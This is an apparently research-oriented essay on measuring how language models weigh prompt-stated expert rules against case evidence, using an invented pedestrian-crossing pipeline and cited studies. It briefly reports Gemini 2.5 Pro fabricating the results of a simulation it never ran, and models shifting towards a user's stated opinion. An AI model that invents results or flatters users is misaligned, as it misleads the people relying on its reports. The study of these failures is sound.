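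This study is weaker evidence about expert priors than it first appears, for two reasons. The features come from real cases, so they are probably correlated, and some of the apparent disagreement may come from regressions dividing the credit among them differently. Cosine similarity also doesn't measure the overall size of the weights. A model that halved every weight in the invented pipeline would score a perfect 1, although it would give the older pedestrian on an unlit night 27% instead of 16.7%. The new invented model scores 0.89 despite giving darkness almost no weight. If the prompt states numerical weights, a tester should compare each one with the model's weight.

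In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) gave models numerical weights for how bad a missed diagnosis, a false alarm and a deferral were relative to one another. They used the same four medical tasks as in their study of stated probabilities, and estimated the weights implied by the models' decisions. The implied weights usually moved in the right direction, but often by the wrong amount. GPT-5 with high reasoning was the most likely to move between 80% and 120% of the way to the target, but it moved the wrong way in 12.5% of settings. With minimal reasoning, it moved the wrong way in 25% of settings and undershot more often than any other model. Llama-4 Scout was the most likely to overshoot. These weights concern the consequences of a decision rather than the evidence for a prediction, but the results are a good reason not to assume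 that a model will apply a weight as the prompt states it.

### JudgeProfile: agreeing on the facts and weighing them differently

In *JudgeProfile*, the largest study of revealed weights in language models, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 21 models to judge which of two answers to a query was better, for 50,013 pairs of answers from 17 public datasets. Separately, they asked which answer had more of each of 87 attributes, such as clarity, factual accuracy and humour. They asked each attribute question twice, swapping the order of the answers the second time, which took 182.7 million calls to the models.

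Two models could prefer different answers because they judged the answers' attributes differently or because they weighted those attributes differently. In one example, 19 models split 11 to 8 over two home-workout plans. All 19 judged the same plan more specific, and all 18 that gave a consistent answer about insight judged the other plan more insightful. Across all pairs, when two models preferred different answers, they still agreed on 85.9% of the attribute comparisons.

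That figure counts only comparisons in which both models gave the same attribute judgment in both orders, which excludes most comparisons. When Cao and colleagues used one order only, agreement on attributes (76.5%) was no higher than agreement on the overall winner (76.7%). Agreement was also lower on some of the attributes that matter most. When two models preferred different answers, they agreed on which was more factually accurate only 64.2% of the time. So the models mostly agree on attributes when their judgments are consistent across orders, but differences in how they judge attributes still matter.

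Cao and colleagues then fitted a logistic regression for each model, predicting its overall choices from its own attribute judgments. The weights predicted about 82% of choices. They were stable, with split-half reliabilities of 0.91 to 0.99, but they differed between models. The average correlation between two models' weights was 0.61, whereas estimation noise alone would have lowered it only to about 0.94. Gemma-3-27B, for instance, gave empathy more weight than correctness. The differences remained when all the regressions used the same set of attribute judgments.

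The test closest to expert priors uses rubrics. For each dataset, Cao and colleagues found the attribute weights that best predicted the reference labels, which record the answer preferred by people, another AI or a benchmark. They put the six most important attributes in the prompt as criteria, then measured how often four models agreed with the labels and how closely the models' weights matched the target weights (cosine similarity times 100).

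| Model | Accuracy without rubric | With rubric | Match to target weights without rubric | With rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 63.8% | 66.8% | 58.9 | 54.2 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 66.7% | 68.1% | 60.5 | 74.3 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 70.8% | 73.3% | 51.2 | 71.5 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 66.9% | 68.1% | 69.9 | 71.9 |

With the rubric, all four models became more accurate, but Qwen3.5-4B's weights moved away from the target. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have wrongly concluded that the rubric had taught Qwen3.5-4B the right priorities. The original attribute judgments also predicted all four models' choices slightly less well with the rubric, so besides changing the weights, the rubric may have changed how the models judged the answers' attributes or combined them.

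The match to the target weights is an imperfect measure. Many of the 87 attributes overlap, such as depth, explanatory depth and detail level, so quite different weights can lead to similar choices. For example, in Cao and colleagues' calculations, a formula using only six attributes matched the full set of target weights less closely than Qwen3.5-9B did with the rubric, yet it was more accurate.

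Without changing the models, they also combined the models' existing attribute judgments using a formula with weights refitted to the reference labels. This raised average agreement with the labels from 66.48% to 71.97%, and all 21 models improved. The attribute judgments evidently already contained much of the useful information, but the models did not combine them in the best way.

A model judging answers has to perceive clarity or insight, but a model predicting behaviour in the crossing pipeline is given the age and the weather as fields, so most of the disagreement about perception should disappear. A judge may also have legitimate preferences of its own, whereas a forecast can be checked against what the pedestrian did. The rubric named its criteria without saying how much each should count, so it is more like a list of factors to consider than a rule that halves the odds. The regression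 method applies directly to predicting behaviour. The finding that naming criteria doesn't fix their weights probably does too, but the study provides little evidence about how models respond to numerical weights.

Studies of simulated behaviour are closer to the pipeline, though they test what models expect without expert rules. *Valuing Time in Silicon* (2025) estimated how much money GPT-4o's simulated travellers would pay to save an hour. The amounts were plausible for people overall, but were closer to those of higher earners than lower earners. *XChoice* (2026) compared models with people on how they spend their time, and found that some open-source models' weights for certain activities were opposite in direction to the human ones. An expert's rules have to shift built-in weights like these.

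### Adding rules one at a time

The invented pipeline has only four rules, but real prompts often have more. Mu, Lu and colleagues (2025) collected system prompts from two public collections of chatbots and found an average of 5.1 guardrails per prompt, meaning requirements that a response clearly either meets or fails. To test how many a model could handle, they added between 1 and 20 if-then rules to an adventure game's system prompt. Each rule required specific text under a specific condition, and nothing in the test contradicted the rules or tried to trick the model. GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and three other models followed a few rules reasonably well, but their pass rates approached zero as the number of rules grew.

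Newer models can follow longer lists of rules. In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) gave five models between 10 and 160 rules for a short essay, such as words to include or avoid. Claude Sonnet 5 followed every rule in 94% of essays with 10 rules, 75% with 20 and 24% with 40. By 80 rules, no model followed every rule in more than 2% of its essays.

These collapses matter less for forecasting than they seem to, because one missed rule makes the whole essay count as a failure, while a forecast that misses one minor rule out of forty may still be usable. If failures are independent, Claude Sonnet 5 followed each rule about 99.4% of the time with 10 rules, when 94% of its essays were perfect, and about 96.5% of the time with 40 rules, when 24% were perfect. The added rules were easier than the first few, so the decline for equally hard rules may be steeper.

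*Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* measures how often 15 models meet each constraint, and how often they meet all of them, when given 1 to 12 constraints. The average pass rate for a single constraint starts at 72% and falls by about 8% of its value with each constraint added. With eight constraints, models met each one about 41% of the time, but met all eight only 5.7% of the time. Even GPT-5.5, by far the best model, met every constraint in fewer than half of its answers once there were seven. Failures on different constraints were nearly independent, so no particular pairing of constraints explained the failures.

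The difficulty of the rules matters as much as their number. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) used very simple rules, each replacing one word with another in meaningless text. GPT-4o mini, an old and small model, could handle 37 or 38 of them while still making 95% of the replacements correctly. When every word in the text needed replacing, it could handle only 18 or 19.

None of these tests asked a model to adjust a probability by a given amount, so they can't tell a developer how many expert priors fit in a prompt. The tester can find out by adding rules one at a time and estimating the weights again at each step. The records should stay the same throughout. *When Instructions Multiply* (2025) criticises earlier benchmarks for changing the task along with the number of instructions, which makes it impossible to know which of the two caused a drop. The new invented model might give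 these results:

| Rules in the prompt | Revealed weight of age |
|---|---|
| Age | −0.60 |
| Age and rain | −0.58 |
| Age, rain and unlit night | −0.37 |
| All four | −0.35 |

Most of the loss occurs when the rule about unlit nights is added. The tester can replace that rule with a placebo to see whether its content matters or just its length. If the weight of age then stays near −0.58, the age and unlit-night rules are interfering with each other, perhaps because both lower the forecast. If the weight still drops, the model has trouble with any third rule. The tester should also add the rules in a different order, since otherwise the third rule is always the same.

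### Changing the order of the rules

If the effects of rules add up, their order should not matter, but studies disagree about whether it does. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* tested up to 12 constraints in random order and found almost no relation between a constraint's position and its pass rate. *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (Purpura, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used up to 20 and found that some models followed the early constraints better, while others did better on the late ones. Kutomanov describes earlier work in which the disadvantage of late instructions was greatest in lists of 150 to 200 and disappeared again in even longer lists.

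The studies may disagree partly because they measure different things. *SCHEDBench* (2026) gave models scheduling problems and changed only the order of the constraints. The share of violated constraints typically changed by 4.5 percentage points, and by 11.6 for Llama 4 Maverick. These are absolute changes, so they count whether reordering helps or hurts. An average over all positions could miss them because improvements on some problems can cancel out losses on others.

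The invented pipeline's four rules can appear in 24 orders, but four are enough to put every rule in every position once:

| Prompt | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Age | Rain | Unlit night | Group |
| B | Rain | Group | Age | Unlit night |
| C | Unlit night | Age | Group | Rain |
| D | Group | Unlit night | Rain | Age |

In these four orders, each rule also comes directly after each of the others exactly once. The tester runs the same records with every prompt and compares the revealed weights. If the weight of an unlit night is −0.10 in prompt A but −0.40 in prompt C, the model can apply the rule when it comes first, and the rule's position explains most of the shortfall. If the weight stays near −0.10 in all four prompts, something other than position causes the shortfall.

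Another useful test is to move the whole list between the system prompt and the user's message. In Eliav's experiment with 160 rules, no placement was best for every model. Putting the rules in the user's message raised Claude Haiku's adherence by 6.6 points and lowered Gemini Flash's by 8.7.

### Stating which rule takes precedence

The age rule lowers the forecast and the rain rule raises it, but they don't conflict. The forecast for an older pedestrian in the rain gets both adjustments. Two rules conflict when they specify different adjustments for the same factor, for example when a general rule multiplies the odds by 1.5 in rain and a rule for this crossing halves them.

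*Control Illusion* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how models handle conflicting instructions. The system prompt contained one instruction, such as writing at least ten sentences, and the user's message contained its opposite, such as writing fewer than five. The models were supposed to follow the system prompt. Each of the six models followed single instructions at least 75% of the time. When the instructions conflicted, they followed only the system prompt's instruction in between 10% (Qwen-7B) and 46% (GPT-4o mini) of responses on average. Most of the models also favoured one kind of instruction over its opposite, whether it was in the system prompt or the user's message.

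With simple instructions, adding "You must always follow this constraint" to the system prompt improved GPT-4o from 47% to 64% and Llama-70B from 14% to 32%, but hardly changed Qwen-7B. These models date from 2024 or earlier. Developers have since trained models to respect the priority of system prompts, so current ones may do much better. *ConInstruct* (2025) found a similar weakness when the instructions were not ranked. Adding a conflicting constraint made models less likely to follow the original one.

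A response can't have both ten sentences and four, but a forecast can be a compromise between two rules. This makes conflicts between priors harder to notice, and also easier to diagnose from the numbers. Starting from 40%, the two invented rain rules could lead to any of these predictions:

| What the model does | Effect of rain in log-odds | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Uses only the rule for this crossing | −0.69 | 25.0% |
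| Uses only the general rule | +0.41 | 50.0% |
| Applies both | −0.29 | 33.3% |
| Averages the two | −0.14 | 36.6% |

The tester first runs the records with both rules, in each order, and no guidance on which takes precedence. The second version adds the sentence "Where a rule for this crossing contradicts a general rule, use only the rule for this crossing." The third gives precedence to the general rule instead. A model that follows the stated precedence should predict about 25% in the second version and 50% in the third. If it predicts 25% in both, it applies the rule for this crossing regardless of the stated precedence. That may be reasonable, but the developer will have to remove the unwanted rule, because ranking it lower has no effect.

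## Testing the balance between a rule and the evidence of the case

In the invented crossing pipeline, the 40% base rate and the age rule together give a 71-year-old a 25% chance of stepping out. If the record also includes her leaning forward at the kerb, the prediction should rise. A tester can use Bayes' rule to calculate how much it should rise, and so measure whether the model balances the age rule and the evidence correctly.

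### Bayes' rule in odds form

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is when the outcome happens than when it does not. Suppose the invented observer finds that 60% of the older pedestrians who crossed had leaned forward first, compared with 10% of those who waited. The likelihood ratio is 60/10, or 6. The prior of 25% is odds of 1/3, and multiplying these by 6 gives new odds of 2, or a probability of 66.7%.

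Counting people gives the same answer. Of 400 older pedestrians, 100 cross and 60 of them lean forward first, while 300 wait and 30 of them lean forward. So 60 of the 90 people who lean forward go on to cross.

A model that ignores the prior in effect starts from even odds and predicts 6/7, or 85.7%. A model that gives the evidence too little weight might predict 30%. A model could also answer 60% by confusing the share of crossing pedestrians who lean forward with the share of leaning pedestrians who cross. To catch this mistake, the tester can change the two figures to 30% and 5%, which keeps the ratio at 6 and the right answer at 66.7%.

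### The two-coefficient test

In log-odds, the prior contributes −1.10 and the evidence +1.79, which add up to +0.69. The test estimates how much of each contribution reaches the model's prediction:

log-odds of the prediction = a × log-odds of the prior + b × log of the likelihood ratio

A model that uses both the rule and the evidence correctly has a = 1 and b = 1. The table shows what other values mean and what the model would predict for the pedestrian who leans forward.

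| a | b | Prediction | What the model does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 66.7% | Uses both correctly |
| 0 | 1 | 85.7% | Ignores the prior |
| 1 | 0.14 | 30.0% | Clings to the prior |
| 1 | 1.5 | 83.0% | Overreacts to the evidence |
| 1.5 | 1 | 53.6% | Exaggerates the prior |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 58.6% | Pulls every prediction towards 50% |
| 0 | 0.387 | 66.7% | Ignores the prior and underuses the evidence |

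The last row shows why testing one case is not enough. The model gets the right answer there because its two errors cancel out, and it would be wrong with almost any other prior.

The tester therefore varies the prior and the evidence separately. Five priors (10%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 90%) and five likelihood ratios (1/6, 1/2, 1, 2 and 6) make 25 combinations, and using each in four scenes takes 100 predictions. If the noise in one prediction has a standard deviation of 0.57, as assumed earlier, the 95% intervals would be about ±0.07 for a and ±0.09 for b. Rounding can distort the most extreme combinations. A prior of 10% with a ratio of 1/6 should give 1.8%, which a model that rounds to the nearest 5% would report as zero.

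Records with a ratio of 1 are especially useful because the evidence favours neither side, so the prediction should equal the prior. Some models may instead average the prior with the probability based on the evidence alone, which is 50% in these records. With a prior of 90%, such a model would predict 70%.

The regression also needs a constant, because a model has a built-in expectation of how often people cross. Suppose the invented model gets a = 0.4, b = 0.95 and a constant of −0.24. One explanation is that it gives 40% of the weight to the stated prior and 60% to a built-in expectation of 40%, since the log-odds of 40% are −0.405 and 0.6 × −0.405 is −0.24. Built-in expectations can be strong. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026), for instance, Claude 3.7 Sonnet put the probability that the man in a scenario was the pilot at about 93%, compared with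 78% for human participants.

At first, the prompt should state the prior as a single figure, such as "25% of pedestrians like this one cross." Otherwise, a low value of a could mean that the model failed to combine the base rate with the age rule. Once the model passes this version, the tester can repeat the test using the base rate and the age rule instead.

If a record contains several pieces of evidence, the test should also vary their order. When Lei and Cooper revealed points on a curve one at a time, the language model's final predictions could change with the order of the points, while a standard statistical model reached the same final state every time.

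*Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) introduced the Bayesian Coherence Coefficient, which correlates a model's updates with those that Bayes' rule predicts, and found higher values in larger and more capable models. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) applied the coefficient to games with hidden information, where models updated in roughly the right way but got worse over long interactions. Like cosine similarity, a correlation doesn't measure the overall size of the updates. A model that always moved a fifth as far as it should would score 1, while the regression would give b = 0.2.

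### When the prompt supplies every number

*From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) provides the most direct evidence about whether models can do this calculation. It tests models in an invented scientific world, so they cannot rely on anything they learned in training. Each of the world's five versions has eight fictional proteins with eight measurable attributes, and the model has to identify an unknown protein from up to six experiments. The prompt gives the probability of each protein before any experiment and the exact distributions that determine the likelihood of each result, so the correct probabilities can be calculated and compared with the model's answer.

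In the simple setting, each experiment reveals one attribute exactly, and a textbook formula gives the likelihoods. Five open-weight models answered without written reasoning, and all were far from the correct probabilities after a few experiments. The models also chose which experiments to run. By the end, they gave the true protein a probability at least 30 percentage points lower than did a program that applied Bayes' rule throughout.

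In one example with four equally probable proteins, a single measurement should have raised one protein to 96.7% and lowered another to 3.3%. Without reasoning, Gemma-4-31B gave them 64.3% and 35.7%. It picked the right protein and correctly ruled out the other two, but the log-odds between the top two shifted only about 17% as far as they should have. A pipeline that stored only the most probable protein would have recorded a correct answer.

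With reasoning, the same model got this example exactly right. Throughout the simple setting, the reasoning models came close to the correct probabilities regardless of how many experiments they had seen. Gemma-4-31B also matched the Bayesian program at identifying proteins. The remaining errors were arithmetic mistakes and answers that ran out of space. The models that Filbry and colleagues inspected often spent thousands of tokens rechecking a result they already had, which would be expensive in a pipeline with many records.

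In the hard setting, the attributes depend on one another in ways that leave no formula for the likelihoods. The usual solution is to simulate many possible proteins and count how often each would produce the observed results. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified this method but could not run code, so it described a simulation it had not carried out and reported made-up results. The table shows its answers in one example, again with four equally probable proteins.

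| Protein | Correct | Reasoning only | Reasoning, told not to simulate | Reasoning and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronocortin | 36.0% | 10.2% | 54.6% | 37.2% |
| Glycorectin | 21.6% | 0.8% | 45.4% | 21.4% |
| Luminase | 16.2% | 4.3% | 0% | 14.8% |
| Somatoplexin | 26.1% | 84.7% | 0% | 26.6% |

When instructed not to simulate, the model stopped inventing results but simplified too much, assigning zero probability to two proteins that together had a 42% chance of including the right one. No later experiment could raise their probability, because zero multiplied by any likelihood ratio is still zero. When it could run code, the model wrote a correct simulation and nearly matched the right answer. Not all reasoning models invent simulations. Gemma-4-31B identified that it could not run code and used approximations instead.

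These results are encouraging for developers who can supply complete numbers and let the model reason. However, the worked examples give every protein the same starting probability, so they test the weight on the evidence (b) but not the weight on an unequal prior (a). The task is also plainly a mathematical exercise. A model might not calculate anything when given an input that doesn't look like one, such as a record of a pedestrian at a kerb.

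### Probabilities from separate conversations

Filbry and colleagues also checked whether models' probabilities are consistent with one another. They asked three models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemma-4-31B and the older Qwen-2.5-32B, forecasting questions about politics, markets and technology. The 30 scenarios were of three kinds: an event and its opposite, whose probabilities should add up to 100%; a series of increasingly strict thresholds, whose probabilities should never rise; and two wordings of the same question, which should get the same answer.

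When asked each question in a separate conversation, almost every model broke each of these requirements in more than half of the scenarios. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a 60% chance that Russia would control at least 70% of the Donbas at the end of October 2026, but an 80% chance that it would control at least 75%. It also gave a 35% chance that China would blockade or quarantine Taiwan by September 2026 and an 88% chance that it would not. When the questions were asked one after another in the same conversation, inconsistencies fell to 10% of scenarios for Gemini and one scenario for Gemma.

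The figures for separate conversations probably exaggerate the problem. Filbry and colleagues counted even the smallest difference as a violation and sampled at a temperature of 0.7, so noise would often produce one. Some of the paired questions also differ in meaning. A court can block a restriction temporarily without striking it down, so a model can reasonably give those two events different probabilities. Still, noise of a few points doesn't explain a pair of probabilities that adds up to 123%.

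This inconsistency will affect any pipeline that sends each record in a separate conversation. In the two-coefficient test, some of it appears as scatter around the fitted line, and more predictions can average that scatter out. Putting all 25 combinations in one conversation would make the answers more consistent, but the model could then infer the purpose of the test from how the prior varied.

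### When the rule comes without likelihoods

Expert rules rarely include likelihoods. An expert may know that older pedestrians cross less often but not have counted how many people lean forward before crossing. Without likelihoods, there is no correct answer for an individual record, so the tester can't tell whether the model overreacted to the evidence.

The weight on the prior, a, can be measured even when the likelihood ratio is unknown. Suppose the invented record mentions that the pedestrian is leaning forward, and the prompt doesn't say how much that matters. The tester runs the record with a stated prior of 25% and again with 40%. The likelihood ratio is the same in both runs, so the prediction should rise by as much as the prior does, which is 0.693 in log-odds. If the prediction goes from 60% to 68%, it has risen by 0.348, and a is 0.5.

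The predictions are not enough to determine the weight the model put on the evidence. With a = 0.5 and no constant, the evidence must have added 0.95 to the log-odds. The model would make the same predictions whether it judged the likelihood ratio to be 2.6 and gave it full weight, or judged it to be 6 and gave it about half weight.

If the pipeline has past records with outcomes, one remedy is to count what share of the people who crossed had leaned forward, and what share of those who waited had. An expert can also estimate the two shares, although people who are good at stating tendencies may be poor at estimating shares.

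Another possibility is to test the model against its own probability estimates. *BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) asks a model for the probability of an outcome, the probability of some evidence if the outcome happens and if it does not, and the probability of the outcome given the evidence. It combines the first three answers using Bayes' rule and compares the result with the fourth. For example, the invented model might estimate that 50% of people who cross lean forward first, compared with 20% of those who wait. The likelihood ratio is then 2.5, which should raise a prior of 25% to 45.5%. If the model predicts 60%, it has overreacted to the evidence, judged by its own estimates.

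This test checks only whether the model's answers are consistent with each other. A model could pass with absurd likelihoods, or fail because it states its likelihoods badly even if its predictions are excellent. The same limit applies to Filbry and colleagues' second task, a game of twenty questions about animals, where no outside source gives the likelihoods. Without reasoning, models' final probabilities were inconsistent with their answers about individual questions, but with reasoning, Gemma-4-31B was mostly consistent for up to ten questions.

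*BASIL* mainly aims to separate sensible updating from flattery. It adds an opinion to the prompt, attributed either to an unnamed third party or to the user, and finds that models shift towards the user's view in a way the evidence doesn't explain. A developer who writes "I believe older pedestrians cross less often" may therefore get a larger effect than one who attributes the rule to a traffic engineer. The tester should use the same attribution as the pipeline.

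### Evidence that swamps a prior and a rule that outlasts the facts

Two studies found opposite errors. *AUTODISCOVERY* (Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that looks for surprising findings in datasets by measuring a language model's belief in a hypothesis before and after an experiment. In a February 2026 update, the researchers describe a test of whether GPT-4o can combine its prior belief with evidence by itself. Without any evidence, the model gave the hypothesis "Health is a strong predictor of lifespan" a score of 0.96. When they showed it 25 facts in favour and 25 against, the score fell to 0.51. They concluded that the model had completely ignored its prior.

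In the other study, published in July 2026, models kept to a rule after it had stopped being true. Ruiz and Cardona-Betancourt (2026), in *Prompt carefully! ChatGPT displays rule-based insensitivity to contingencies*, had four models play rock–paper–scissors, choosing before each round whether to face Sam or Alex. For the first 40 rounds, choosing the weaker opponent gave a 70% chance of winning. The opponents then swapped strengths for the next 40. Some prompts included a rule about the opponent who was weaker at first, such as "Sam is not very good at this game". With the rule, all four models were slow to adapt to the reversal. GPT 5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast hardly adapted, while Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4.5 adapted more readily. Extended reasoning helped little overall, and its effect varied between models.

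| | Agarwal and colleagues | Ruiz and Cardona-Betancourt |
|---|---|---|
| Prior | The model's own belief, which the prompt did not state | A sentence in the prompt about one opponent |
| Evidence | 50 statements, half on each side | The results of successive rounds |
| Outcome | The score fell from 0.96 to 0.51 | The models kept favouring the same opponent |
| Error in terms of the test | a close to 0 | b too low once the odds had reversed |

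If the 50 facts were equally strong and balanced, their combined likelihood ratio would be 1, and the score should have stayed at 0.96 instead of falling to 0.51. The explicit update that Agarwal and colleagues recommend gives 0.74, which is also too low by this standard. Their formula pools true-or-false answers from before and after the evidence, so it roughly averages the two scores.

But a ratio of 1 may be wrong too. If health strongly predicts lifespan, 25 good facts against it would be hard to find. A fall from 0.96 to 0.51 would be correct if the facts were about 23 times more probable under a false hypothesis than a true one. Whether they were depends on how the researchers chose them, and 25 facts deliberately collected for each side reveal very little about whether the hypothesis is true. The case also involves only one hypothesis and an old model. Agarwal and colleagues point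 out that repeated true-or-false answers exaggerate moderate beliefs, so GPT-4o may initially have been less confident than 0.96.

Some persistence is sensible in the game. A player who believed that opponents' skills never change would need about 40 bad rounds to cancel out 40 good ones, and would have reason to stay with Sam for most of the second half. The important comparison is therefore with the runs that had no rule but the same odds and the same reversal. Models were less responsive when given the rule, even though one remark about Sam's skill adds little to what 40 rounds have already shown.

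Both errors may occur because the model gives most weight to plain statements in its prompt. In the test by Agarwal and colleagues, the evidence was stated plainly and the prior wasn't in the prompt. In the game, the rule was stated plainly, but the model had to add up the evidence from a series of results. Neither study tested this explanation. A tester can do so by presenting the same evidence once as a summary ("Sam has won 14 of the last 20 rounds") and once as a list of individual results. If the summary changes the prediction much more, the form of the evidence matters as well as its strength.

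Other studies also differ on which error is more common. In *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026), reasoning models gained little from prior information when choosing experiments. The researchers found that the models overreacted to new data rather than relying too heavily on the prior. In poker, by contrast, Ilanyan and Jain, in *Miscalibrated Belief Updates in LLM Agents under Strategic Uncertainty*, found that Llama-3.1-70B took too little account of its opponent's actions. Its estimates of the opponent's hand were slightly closer to what the cards alone implied than to a full update. It also gave far too little weight to how common different types of hand are. Because a model can underuse both the prior and the evidence, the test estimates two coefficients instead of placing the model on a single scale from favoring the prior to favoring the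 evidence.

### When departing from Bayes' rule helps

A model whose coefficients differ from 1 may still predict well. In *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026) compared several ways for models to take account of evidence. They scored each by the information processing gap, which they describe as the deviation from Bayesian updates. Some methods were nearly Bayesian, while others seemed to rely on a learned rule of thumb, which often led to better results on the task than an exact Bayesian calculation did. Chen, Jörke and colleagues infer that the models' probabilities described the world poorly, so calculating exactly with them carried the errors through.

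The invented pipeline shows how this can happen. Suppose the prompt gives a likelihood ratio of 6 for leaning forward and another 6 for looking at the car, but everyone who does one also does the other. Multiplying the two gives 36, which raises the 25% prior to 92.3%. The second cue adds no information, so the right answer comes from applying only one ratio of 6, which gives 66.7%. A model with b = 0.5 would also give 66.7%, because half the logarithm of 36 is the logarithm of 6.

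A low b in a test with overlapping cues could therefore reflect good judgement. The tester should avoid this ambiguity by using one piece of evidence per record at first, or by stating that the cues are independent. Comparing predictions with real outcomes can then show whether discounting overlapping cues improves the predictions.

### Hints that experience can correct

*Integration of Language and Experience via the Instructed Bandit Task* (Su, Ho and Gureckis) studies how advice and experience combine over time. A player chooses among five options 20 times. Each choice earns points, which vary around a different average for each option. Before starting, the player may get a helpful hint, such as which option is best, or a misleading one. The players were 61 people, Centaur (the language model trained to imitate people's choices) and a Bayesian program.

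The program multiplies three terms: the prior probability of each possibility, how well that possibility fits the points earned so far, and how well it fits the hint. A parameter sets the weight of the hint, much as the parameter a sets the weight of the prior. Su and colleagues assign a probability of zero to any possibility that contradicts a hint such as "Arm 1 is more than 25". Such a hint is effectively an instruction, since no number of low rewards could overturn it. A hint such as "Arm 1 is around 40" only makes distant values less probable, so it works as a prior.

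All three kinds of player did better with helpful hints than with none, and worse with misleading ones. People and Centaur didn't fully trust the hints, since they spent five to seven rounds trying other options after a hint had told them which was best. Players given a misleading hint started out worse than those without one, then improved. Su and colleagues take this to mean that every player learned from experience that the hint was false.

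That conclusion goes a little too far. In the scenario for which the paper shows learning curves, the options were worth 10, 20, 40, 60 and 70 points on average, and the misleading hint was that the option worth 20 was better than the one worth 60. A player could find the 70-point option, and so get a perfect score, while still believing the hint. Counting how often players chose the 20-point option over the 60-point one would be a better test.

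Centaur's choices were very close to people's, much closer than the Bayesian program's. Because its developers trained it to match people's choices, the result is better evidence of how people balance advice and experience than of how an ordinary language model would. The design would still suit a prediction pipeline well. The tester could give the model a wrong base rate for a crossing, add past outcomes from that crossing a few at a time, and record how many outcomes it takes before the predictions follow them.

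### Telling a model to reason like a Bayesian

One possible remedy for poor updating is to ask for better updating in the prompt. Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, tested this and 36 other changes to a simple forecasting prompt. They tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3.1 405B on 100 questions whose answers became known in December 2024. They scored the forecasts by mean squared error, where lower is better and always answering 50% scores 0.25.

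The prompt that encouraged Bayesian reasoning made the score worse by 0.030. The models' average scores were between 0.208 and 0.227, so this loss would erase most of their advantage over always answering 50%. In the main analysis, only one other prompt significantly reduced accuracy; it asked the model to propose several forecasts, evaluate them and select one. None of the 37 prompts significantly improved accuracy. In a simpler analysis, asking for the historical frequency of similar events before considering the details helped slightly, as did asking in how many of 100 similar cases the event would occur.

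The Bayesian prompt also produced the boldest forecasts, averaging 19.9 percentage points away from 50%, compared with 13.4 for the basic prompt. This would be expected if the model made up likelihood ratios and multiplied them as though they were independent, as in the example of leaning forward and looking. But boldness alone can't explain the Bayesian prompt's poor results, since asking for step-by-step reasoning also made forecasts bolder (17.2 points) and, if anything, slightly improved them.

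In a second study, Schoenegger and colleagues added two early reasoning models, o1 and o1-mini, and tested longer prompts on all six models. They left out the Bayesian prompt but included a related one, in which the model estimated the odds of the event, then the new odds if various other statements were true, and finally an overall figure. This was the only prompt that significantly reduced accuracy, and it worsened the score by 0.023.

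These experiments don't show how newer models would respond to an instruction to reason in a Bayesian way. The results from Filbry and colleagues suggest that current reasoning models would make far fewer mistakes in the calculation. But in a forecasting question the model also has to estimate the likelihoods, and correct arithmetic doesn't improve a bad estimate. The instruction is more likely to help if the prompt also supplies likelihoods based on actual counts.

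## Testing for irrelevant cues and for misuse of demographic rules

A model can apply the age rule in the invented crossing pipeline and still predict a higher chance of crossing because the pedestrian is wearing a red coat. A tester can reveal this with a swap test, which changes only one field of a record and compares the two predictions. Coat colour is a good field to start with, because no rule mentions it and the invented expert sees no reason it would matter. Names are harder to use, since a woman called Doris is probably older than one called Kayla. A name is irrelevant only if the record already gives the person's age and anything else the name might suggest about them.

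### Comparing an irrelevant field with a rule

Almost any change to a prompt can change a model's answer, so a swap test needs a baseline. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) changed the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and DeepSeek-R1 gave a different answer to 14.9% of them. Rewording a single sentence changed 14.1% of the answers, so the 14.9% figure alone is not good evidence of gender bias.

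They recommend comparing each swap with a paraphrase that changes about the same share of the text, or with an added sentence unrelated to the question. They then re-examined an earlier study, which had found that patients' gender and writing style influenced models' treatment advice. Only 5 of 120 tests showed an effect larger than the baseline, and about six would do so by chance at the 5% level. The method did detect a clear gender bias when models guessed people's occupations from short biographies.

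Yang, Levy and colleagues also found that counting changed answers is a weak test, so the tester should compare the stored probabilities in log-odds. Suppose each change below, made to 223 records, gives these results:

| Change | Average shift in log-odds | Average size of the shift, ignoring direction |
|---|---|---|
| None (the same prompt again) | 0.00 | 0.64 |
| One sentence reworded | +0.01 | 0.68 |
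| Grey coat becomes red | +0.24 | 0.67 |
| Age 30 becomes 70, with the age rule in the prompt | −0.69 | 0.86 |

The values in the right-hand column are large even when nothing changes, because noise moves individual predictions up and down. On that measure, the red coat has no more effect than a rewording. But the shifts from rewording cancel out, whereas the red coat raises predictions by 0.24 on average, give or take about 0.1. For a 70-year-old, that raises a prediction of 25% to about 30%.

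The coat has about 35% as much influence as age. The coat may matter more than the age rule, since part of the age effect would exist without the rule. The rule contributed only 0.154 in the deletion test described earlier.

A reasonable pass mark has two parts, and the coat fails both. The whole confidence interval for the irrelevant field should lie within ±0.15, the limit already set for predictions that the rule should not change. The shift should also be less than a fifth of the rule's effect, because a shift of 0.1 is large if the rule's effect is only 0.15.

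An average can hide opposite effects. For example, a red coat might raise predictions in daylight and lower them at night. The tester should therefore also check whether the shifts from adding the cue vary more between records than the shifts from rewording.

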